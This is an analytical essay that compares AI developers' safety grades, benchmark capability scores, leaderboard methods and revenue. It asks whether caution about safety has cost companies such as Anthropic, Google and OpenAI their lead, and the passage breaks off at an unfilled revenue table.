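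A gap in points does not convert into months at a fixed rate. American models took about six months to go from GPT-5, at roughly 800 points, to Opus 4.6, at 999, then gained another 261 points in about two months. At the slower pace, CAISI's 28-point margin of error for DeepSeek equals a little under a month, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a lag of eight months. The lag also depends on when someone measures it, because it grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly.

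DeepSeek's technical report gives a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results show that both figures can be right, because the lag depends on which benchmarks are used. On the first three benchmarks in the table above, DeepSeek averages 41 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56 percent. On the other six (counting the mathematics contests separately), DeepSeek averages 87.8 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2 percent. Judged on those six alone, DeepSeek would appear to have matched a two-month-old model.

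DeepSeek need not have misreported anything, and CAISI reproduced its published result on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's report included none of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed badly. Two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are also not public, so developers can't easily train their models for them. The scores alone don't show whether V4 Pro was tuned to public tests or is simply weaker at hacking, long programming tasks and abstract puzzles.

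### Criticisms of CAISI

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI, and a finding that Chinese models are behind suits that government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency probably has a political agenda. It adds that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

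CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also published findings in DeepSeek's favour, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks.

But committing to the benchmarks in advance doesn't make the choice neutral. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, and its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses only one benchmark each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro did badly on both. In a plain average of the nine results, it is 4.8 percentage points behind Opus 4.6, but averaging within each area first increases the gap to 7.7. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only a sample of the tasks. Outsiders couldn't fully check the work when CAISI released the evaluation, because it hadn't yet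 published a detailed account of its method or of PortBench.

The steadier gap on the Artificial Analysis index is a weaker objection than it first appears. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dated 30 April, lists V4 Pro at 52 points and GPT-5.5 at 60. By 16 June, Artificial Analysis had revised its index and scored the same two models at 44 and 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap had grown from 8 points to 11, although neither company had replaced its model. Artificial Analysis has also published estimates for some older models while its own tests were pending, which makes the early part of its trend less certain.

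80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from later in 2026, makes a rougher comparison across dozens of tests and puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. The date and models differ, but this estimate is closer to CAISI's eight months than to DeepSeek's two. A lag of six to eight months seems the better estimate, though with more uncertainty than CAISI's margins of error suggest.

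### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI covers a longer period with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, also places model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. But the ECI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, where CAISI uses results on individual tasks. It also estimates a slope for each benchmark, meaning how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

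score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 130 should score 27 percent and one with an ECI of 150 should score 73 percent. A model with an ECI of 180 should score 98 percent, so even a large further improvement would hardly show. To measure that improvement, Epoch needs harder benchmarks that some of the same models have also taken. Chains of overlapping results let it compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two have no benchmark in common.

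Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that launched with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four of them. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's score can shift slightly when other models or benchmarks are added.

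Some of the results come from the developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch tries to correct for this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It also warns that developers can optimise for well-known benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI would understate their distance from the frontier. The ECI can also give a low score to a specialised model that is excellent in its own field.

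Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, says that Google DeepMind funded the research and had researchers take part in it, but the index is an independent Epoch product.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average and doesn't use a statistical model of difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026, which combines nine evaluations. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score. A weighted average is easy to understand, but the result depends on which tests the company includes and how much weight it gives each one.

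AI models grade some of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index. The largest office-work test uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models the index also ranks. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce the bias this could cause. The index also gives a little weight to behaviour that people might call careful. One test, worth 5 percent of the index, gives no credit for a task if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, and another 5 percent depends on how rarely the model gives false answers. If careful models rank higher on this index, a small part of that link would therefore come from how Artificial Analysis built it.

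Artificial Analysis revises its Intelligence Index often, with nine versions in force during 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how much a revision can matter. On 26 October it was fourth with 55 points, 3 behind the leader (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). Two days later Artificial Analysis released version 5, on which the model had 46 points and was 12 behind the leader (IT之家, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). A month later the gap was 18 points (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

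| Date | Index version | Leader | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 28 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 27 November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 47 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points. Nine of those came with the new version, while the leading model and the Chinese model stayed the same. The other six came from Anthropic's new model, which raised the top score by 7 while Kimi K3.1 Pro gained 1. Kimi's gain may reflect the regrading of a physics test in November. Most of the change was in the measurement, though a reader who saw only the October and November headlines might think that Moonshot had fallen far behind in a month.

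Version 5 may still be the more accurate one. IT之家 reported that 60 percent of its weight now rests on tests that are private or have hidden answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond, a hard set of academic questions, and Opus 5.5 scored 68. That test counts for a tenth of the index, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. But Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects and weights. It dropped GDPval-AA, an office-work test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro had nearly matched Opus 5.5, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The totals therefore don't show how much of the lost ground came from secret questions and how much from different ones.

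The previous Kimi model, Kimi K3, also fell further behind after revisions. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it within three points of Claude Fable 5. In the results published with version 4.3, after the September revisions, it trailed by six points, 44 to 50. The revisions since June have repeatedly widened the gap between Chinese open-weight models and American ones as the tests became harder or less public. This is consistent with the suspicion that the older public benchmarks overstated the performance of models behind the frontier.

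Yet about a week after version 5 came out, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again. It based this on finance tests, including one on which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both reports could be accurate, because a model can catch up in one field and still be well behind on average.

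A model's score also depends on how much computing effort it spends on a task, which developers let customers choose. Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At its lowest setting, it would score about 35, below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Headline rankings usually compare models at or near their most expensive settings, which many customers never use.

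The ECI is the safer choice for tracking change over several years. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race, switched to it in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for long-run comparisons, modeled on Epoch's. Its main index is more useful for comparing current models under one version.

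### Human-preference arenas

Users of Arena, known as LMArena in 2025, enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the same kind of curve that CAISI uses, but with an opposing model in place of the task. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

Votes capture qualities that exams miss, such as whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read. But voters often can't tell whether a difficult answer is correct, and they may prefer a long, friendly reply to a short, accurate one. A developer can therefore raise a model's ranking by training it to please voters, without making it more capable. Models probably also lose votes when they refuse requests, so this kind of ranking may favour models with fewer safeguards.

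The best-known example is from April 2025, when Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the contests and found that style and tone had played an important part in the result. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

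Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of about two million Arena contests, that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the months before Llama 4. Choosing the best result raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good, because chance affects every measurement. If 27 identical models each received a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be, on average, about 20 points above the true value.

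The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena contests, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test made from similar prompts. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said that every developer was free to submit more models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, but the Llama 4 case shows that the problem was real.

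Private testing on Arena favours developers with the staff to prepare many versions of a model, and those include both careful and careless companies. Arena ratings are therefore a poor measure of who leads in capability. They are more relevant to the market version of the claim, because they show what users like.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue shows what customers will pay for, which depends on price, advertising, distribution and trust as well as on a model's capability. The figures companies announce are often run rates, which scale current revenue up to a full year. If a company's monthly sales grow in equal steps from zero one December to $1 billion the next, its run rate is then $12 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $6.5 billion. Comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue would exaggerate the first company's lead.

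User counts have similar problems. 80,000 Hours compares about 380 million monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot with more than twice as many weekly users of ChatGPT. A monthly count includes people who visit only once in the month, so the gap would be larger if both were counted weekly. Free users also count the same as paying ones.

Open-weight developers are especially hard to rank, because people can use their models without paying them or appearing in their statistics. The Decoder reported that Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. The Chinese developer's sales might not reflect that influence at all. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, a much wider gap than a lag of a few months in capability would suggest.

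Customers may also have good reasons to buy the weaker product. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of business strategy tasks, but cost $3.48 per task compared with $0.03. A company with thousands of simple tasks could sensibly choose DeepSeek, while one with a few difficult tasks might pay for Claude.

People often mix these measures when they talk about who is winning. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many Americans believe China is catching up because they combine capability with other supposed advantages, several of which matter little for building frontier models. Mixing measures can also make it impossible to refute the claim that less safety-focused developers lead, if its supporters can switch from benchmarks to downloads whenever such a developer does poorly on benchmarks.

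### Unreleased models

All of these measures miss models that developers keep private. CAISI's trend lines, for example, include only publicly released models. Even a model with a published score may be unavailable to users, as Claude Fable 5 was in June 2026 when it led the Artificial Analysis index by four points.

A developer may also have a stronger version of a model than the one it releases. For the open-weight release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data to avoid spreading the ability to carry out attacks. On the company's own hacking test, the original solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the open-weight version solved 81 percent, according to kv.by. Testing only the open-weight version would therefore underestimate Moonshot's hacking capability.

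Judging developers by their public models probably underestimates cautious developers the most. CAISI found DeepSeek eight months behind publicly available American models when Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos. DeepSeek was probably further behind the best model in existence, and Anthropic could build more capable models than those it had made public.

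## How developers compare on safety and capability

In mid-July 2026, companies with better safety grades generally had stronger models, which is close to the opposite of what the capability version of the claim predicts. The safety scores below come from the Summer 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in which experts grade companies mostly on public evidence. The capability scores are Epoch AI's, for the best model each company had released by 17 July.

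| Company | FLI score | Safety rank | Best model | ECI | Capability rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 6 | 0 |
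| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. The last column takes the difference d between a company's two ranks and squares it. Only Z.ai and xAI have different ranks on the two lists, and their squares add up to 8. For n companies the correlation is

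ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (9 × 80) = 0.93.

With nine companies, a correlation must be at least about 0.70, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If safety and capability were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation that large about one time in twenty. This threshold is only a rough guide here because FLI did not pick the companies at random.

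The order in the middle of the table is uncertain, because the five companies from Google DeepMind down to Z.ai are within 2.6 points of each other and Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for their models all overlap. If the true capability order of these five were the reverse of their safety order, the correlation would drop to 0.67, just short of statistical significance. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is much larger, at 7.1 points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so that lead is about half a year of progress.

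### A second index and a later date

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives scores for five of the nine companies on the same date. Anthropic had 60 points, OpenAI 59, xAI 54, and Meta and Z.ai 51 each. Google DeepMind, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no model above 50, but an older version of the index suggests an order for them. According to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), Google was slightly ahead of Alibaba and well ahead of DeepSeek on 7 June, and Mistral had no model in the top 13. The correlation between capability and the safety scores is 0.78 with that order, and would be 0.44 with the least favourable order of the four.

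The result depends on including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the correlation among the remaining six companies isn't significant on either index. With only six companies, it would have to be about 0.89 to reach significance.

| Capability measure | All nine companies | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 17 July | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Artificial Analysis index, 17 July | 0.78 | 0.64 |
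| ECI, 13 August | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Needed for significance | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The bottom row of results uses the same safety scores with capability scores from four weeks later. In that time, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Google all released better models. DeepSeek's best score rose by 6 points, which put it level with Meta, and Alibaba and xAI passed both. The correlation among the six lower-graded companies almost vanished, and what remained was due to Mistral, which ranked last on both safety and capability. The other five have a correlation of −0.5, but five companies are far too few to support a conclusion.

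So the July figure of 0.93 exaggerates how orderly the relationship is. The two companies with the highest safety grades clearly led in capability, and the company with the lowest grade was well behind everyone else. Among the companies in between, a better safety grade didn't reliably go with a better model, and the order kept changing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among all developers, a position Moonshot AI had held in July.

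Moonshot, which FLI did not grade, is also the most important omission from the comparison. Its Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored 157.3 on the ECI, ahead of every company in the table except Anthropic and OpenAI. The July correlation for ten companies would be 0.81 if FLI had graded Moonshot between Alibaba and xAI, and 0.61 if it had graded Moonshot last, slightly below the 0.65 needed for statistical significance with ten companies.

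For the whole group, none of these variations produces the negative correlation that the capability version of the claim requires. Arena's ranking by public vote doesn't either, although models probably lose votes there for refusing requests. In a copy of the July ranking that the bank MUFG (2026) published, Meta and Google DeepMind are ahead of OpenAI, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have no model in the top 25. The correlation is between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on how those last three are ordered.

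The safety scores partly reward disclosure, and each comparison covers only one point in time. A supporter of the claim could reply that a less careful company might take the lead and lose it between comparisons.

### Who set each capability record

A list of record holders addresses that objection better than any single ranking. The table lists every model that, according to Epoch AI, had the highest ECI score when it was released, from GPT-4 to the end of August 2026.

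| Start of lead | Company | Record-setting models and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (126.2) |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6), GPT-4o (128.8) |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini (136.6), o1 (142.7) |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) |
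| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 (147.1), o3-pro (147.5), GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.3) |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) |

OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. No other company set any. From GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, OpenAI led on about 80 percent of days, Anthropic on 16 percent and Google DeepMind on 3 percent.

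Most leads were short. Epoch AI calculated in July 2026 that GPT-4 led for 352 days, but that the models after it led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those later leads was o1's, at 98 days. When the lead changes this often, even a modest delay can prevent a company from taking it, which gives some support to the counterfactual version of the claim.

Some of the changes are also too small to be certain. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the July edition, but Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead in the September edition. Anthropic's current lead on this index could therefore be a tie, though Fable 5 also led the Artificial Analysis index from its release in June until at least mid-July.

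The same uncertainty applies to models that scored just below the record. Among the lower-graded companies, xAI came closest with Grok 4, which scored 146.9 in July 2025. That was 0.6 points below o3-pro, so Grok 4 may have been level with the best model for the four weeks before GPT-5 came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 1.0 point below the record in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 3.0 points below it in January 2025.

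By November 2026 the record had risen to 174 points, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. Globaia counted 12 changes of leading developer since GPT-4, compared with nine in the table above. Some of the extra changes may come from recalculated scores rather than new releases. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk requests about cyberattacks and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without those restrictions, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has vetted.

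The three companies that now have the highest safety grades set every record on the list up to September 2026. But the records don't show that the most cautious company leads, since Anthropic has the best grade and OpenAI led for about five times as long. The 2026 grades are also weak evidence of how careful each company was in 2023, when GPT-4 began its long lead.

### The leaders weakened their own pledges

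According to the Future of Life Institute, the four companies with the highest safety grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Their lead over the other five companies on safety does not reflect this decline in their commitments.

Anthropic made the clearest change. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

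OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for dangerous capabilities, to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that relaxing the rules did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind also says in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It argues that some precautions do little good unless most of the industry takes them.

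In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. FLI lists Meta among four companies that have since retreated from their pledges, and says that some of the four had made those pledges conditional on rivals' behaviour.

These conditions have a reasonable argument behind them. If one company pauses and an equally capable rival doesn't, the danger arises anyway, and the company that cared more about it has less influence over what happens next. But the argument assumes the claim is true. It shows that the leaders believe caution would make them lose their position, not that caution has done so.

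FLI's reviewers called the changes "moving goalposts" and wrote that they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One problem is that if each company promises to pause only when the others do, all of them can keep going without breaking their word, even if they would all prefer to stop. The reviewers also doubted whether the remaining rules would hold under pressure. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

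Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies warrant, since they keep many safeguards. Anthropic, for example, limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026, two months after it gave up the pause pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Their views may affect how severely they judge the changes, but the companies' own policies confirm that at least some companies rewrote their pledges.

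The retreat had a limited effect on the grades. Anthropic kept its overall C+ and still got a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade in that domain. OpenAI fell from C+ to C. The reviewers graded the companies against an absolute standard that none of them came close to meeting, so a company can weaken a promise and still rank first.

### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI published less about GPT-4.1 than it had led people to expect. It released the model, which was aimed mainly at software developers, on 14 April 2025 without a system card. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one.

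Epoch's scores support the factual part of that explanation. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, about 5 points below OpenAI's own o1 and 7 below the record at the time. Two days later OpenAI released o3, which took the record, with a system card. Leaving out the card for GPT-4.1 can't have won OpenAI the lead. But it left customers without the usual account of how OpenAI had tested a model that many of them would build products on, and a model can cause harm even if it isn't the best available.

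Gemini 2.5 Pro is more favourable to the claim. Google released the model in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But people could already use the model, which was the most capable anyone had released.

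Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, as OpenAI was releasing o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore held the record for about three weeks, nearly all of that time without a model card. If Google had waited to release the model and the card together, it would have had almost no time in the lead.

Releasing before the paperwork was ready gave Google a real but small advantage. OpenAI still overtook Google at about the same time as it would have otherwise, and Google did not end up with a better model. If Google's statement about its testing is accurate, it saved time by delaying disclosure, not by testing less. Shortened testing would be more serious, but a missing document does not establish that it happened.

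### Whether looser rules brought gains

If weakening its safety pledges helped a company advance faster, its models should have improved more quickly after the change than before it. Epoch's scores allow a rough check of this for the two companies whose changes are easiest to date.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's best score rose noticeably faster after the company revised its safety policy. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, the month it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its best score rose by 8.1 points in the 129 days from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and by 7.5 points in the 124 days from Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI released o3 the day after revising its framework. Its best score rose by 13 points a year between o1 and o3, and by 14 points a year over the following year. For the frontier as a whole, Epoch AI finds a steady straight-line rise since September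 2024.

These comparisons could miss an effect because each score has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points. Some of the benefit might also appear only in later releases, since a developer needs months to turn freed-up staff or computing power into a better model. Anthropic's record in November, well above its June score, would fit such a delay.

Anthropic's use of AI to help with its research fits the timing of its speedup better than its decision to give up its pause pledge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR found Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The acceleration began roughly four months before the company gave up the pledge. METR guessed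 that about 80 percent of the speedup in October 2026 came from using AI in research, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

There is also little sign that the old pledge had slowed Anthropic down. No public record shows that the company ever paused development because of it. Dropping the pledge could still prevent a future delay. It might have forced Anthropic to stop at the next capability level, though outsiders can't tell whether it would have.

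FLI's grades allow a broader test because FLI assessed eight of the nine companies in both December 2025 and July 2026. The table shows how each company's grade and best ECI score changed.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Best ECI, end of 2025 | Best ECI, 17 July 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 155.1 | 161.7 | 6.6 |
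| Google DeepMind | C | C | 153.1 | 154.6 | 1.5 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 133.0 | 154.3 | 21.3 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 143.9 | 152.0 | 8.1 |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 144.8 | 153.6 | 8.8 |
| xAI | D | F | 146.9 | 153.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 146.5 | 149.2 | 2.8 |

The four companies whose safety grades fell gained less on average (6.1 points) than the four whose grades held steady (11.0). Most of that difference comes from Meta, which started far behind and had just rebuilt its AI division. Without Meta, the average for the steady group is 7.6, which is still higher. Using the scores from 13 August raises all the averages but leaves them in the same order. A grade can also fall because reviewers became stricter or new evidence emerged about old behaviour, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company cut back on safety.

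The four developers that weakened their pause pledges also made uneven gains. Meta and Anthropic gained the most in the table, while Google DeepMind gained the least and fell from first place in November 2025 to 8 points behind the leader by July.

Anthropic's own measurements, as reported by Globaia, give a rough limit on how much it could gain by moving computing power away from safety. In one week of July 2026, 6 percent of its research and development computing went to safety. Moving all of it to capability work would have increased the computing power for that work by about 6.4 percent. Globaia estimates that computing power for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so an extra 6.4 percent equals about two weeks of growth. The true figure is probably higher, because Anthropic counted work that served both purposes as capability work, and the calculation leaves out researchers'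 time and any delay to a release. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review before METR reached a conclusion.

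## Whether holding back cost developers users and revenue

The best evidence that caution about safety loses developers users and revenue comes from 2022. Google and Anthropic each had a working chatbot that year but did not release it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November and won a lead among consumers that it still holds four years later. But this supports the claim only if Google and Anthropic waited because of safety.

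### Why Google kept LaMDA back

Google had built its chatbot on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Soon after ChatGPT's release, employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google's models were just as capable as OpenAI's, according to Techyes (2022). Slashdot quotes Dean as saying that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

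The executives' worries included bias, toxic language and invented facts. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* describes a fear of answers that sounded legitimate but were significantly wrong. Gizmodo adds that the executives expected a chatbot's mistakes to damage trust in Google's other products.

Google's decision to wait was partly caution in the sense used here, because biased or toxic answers can harm the people who read them. Google also wanted to protect its name, a different motive that led to the same choice. It may also have had a commercial reason, since it earns most of its money from search advertising and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on adverts.

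All of these accounts come from one report by the broadcaster CNBC, about a meeting where the executives had to explain to their own staff why a rival was getting the attention. The executives had a reason to say they had chosen to wait, because that is more flattering than saying they had been slow.

Google's standards seem to have been flexible. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. Chatbots still invented facts then, so Google had probably accepted a risk that it had refused in December. The race model described earlier predicts that close competition will make a careful developer less careful in this way.

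### Why Anthropic kept Claude back

Safety explains more of Anthropic's decision to delay Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME magazine, reports that the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Chief executive Dario Amodei chose to do more internal safety testing instead of releasing it. ChatGPT appeared about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

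Amodei said again on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He also called the decision to hold it back "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

These are one man's explanations, given afterwards, and a reputation for caution is useful to his company. TIME's owner also runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic, as the profile discloses. Still, Anthropic had the model and didn't release it, and Google's reputation explains its delay better than any obvious commercial motive explains Anthropic's. A lack of computing power might have played a part, because a company of 50 people would have struggled to serve millions of users.

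Amodei worried mainly that releasing Claude might start a race, and less about what Claude would do to its users. OpenAI started that race anyway. Anthropic therefore gave up an earlier release for at most a few months' delay in the race. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Perrigo writes that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but he gives no calculation. The sum is plausible only if Anthropic would have gained a large share of the business that OpenAI won. OpenAI had Microsoft's funding, and an equally good chatbot from an unknown company might have attracted far fewer people, though releasing one might also have made Anthropic famous. Anthropic's 2022 decision to wait is good evidence that holding back lost it an opportunity, but the value of that opportunity is hard to estimate from it.

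### Bing's early release

Microsoft took the opposite approach in February 2023, when it added a chatbot running on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Within days, the chatbot had insulted some users and told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions.

The early release did little to raise Bing's share of searches. StatCounter, which estimates search use from web traffic, put that share at about 3 percent worldwide before the launch and 3.4 percent at the end of 2023.

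The chatbot's faults may not explain why Bing gained so little. Google is the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and people rarely change it, so even a flawless chatbot might not have helped Bing much. ChatGPT had no established rival to displace because few people had used anything like it. Being early seems to have helped mainly when people didn't have to give up an existing habit.

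### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

OpenAI started with a large revenue lead over Anthropic and kept it through 2025. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has put its annual revenue run rate at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Anthropic booked revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Run rates and booked revenue are different measures, but that difference can't explain gaps this large.

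On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic had the most capable released model for about four months of 2024, but it still finished the year with a small fraction of OpenAI's sales. If Anthropic had lost only a few months of income by waiting in 2022, it should have recovered faster once its models were as good. The slow recovery suggests that OpenAI's early release gave it a more lasting advantage, such as a familiar name and millions of habitual ChatGPT users.

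In 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI. The second-quarter figures in the table are calculated from the third-quarter figures and the growth rates that each company reported or told investors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
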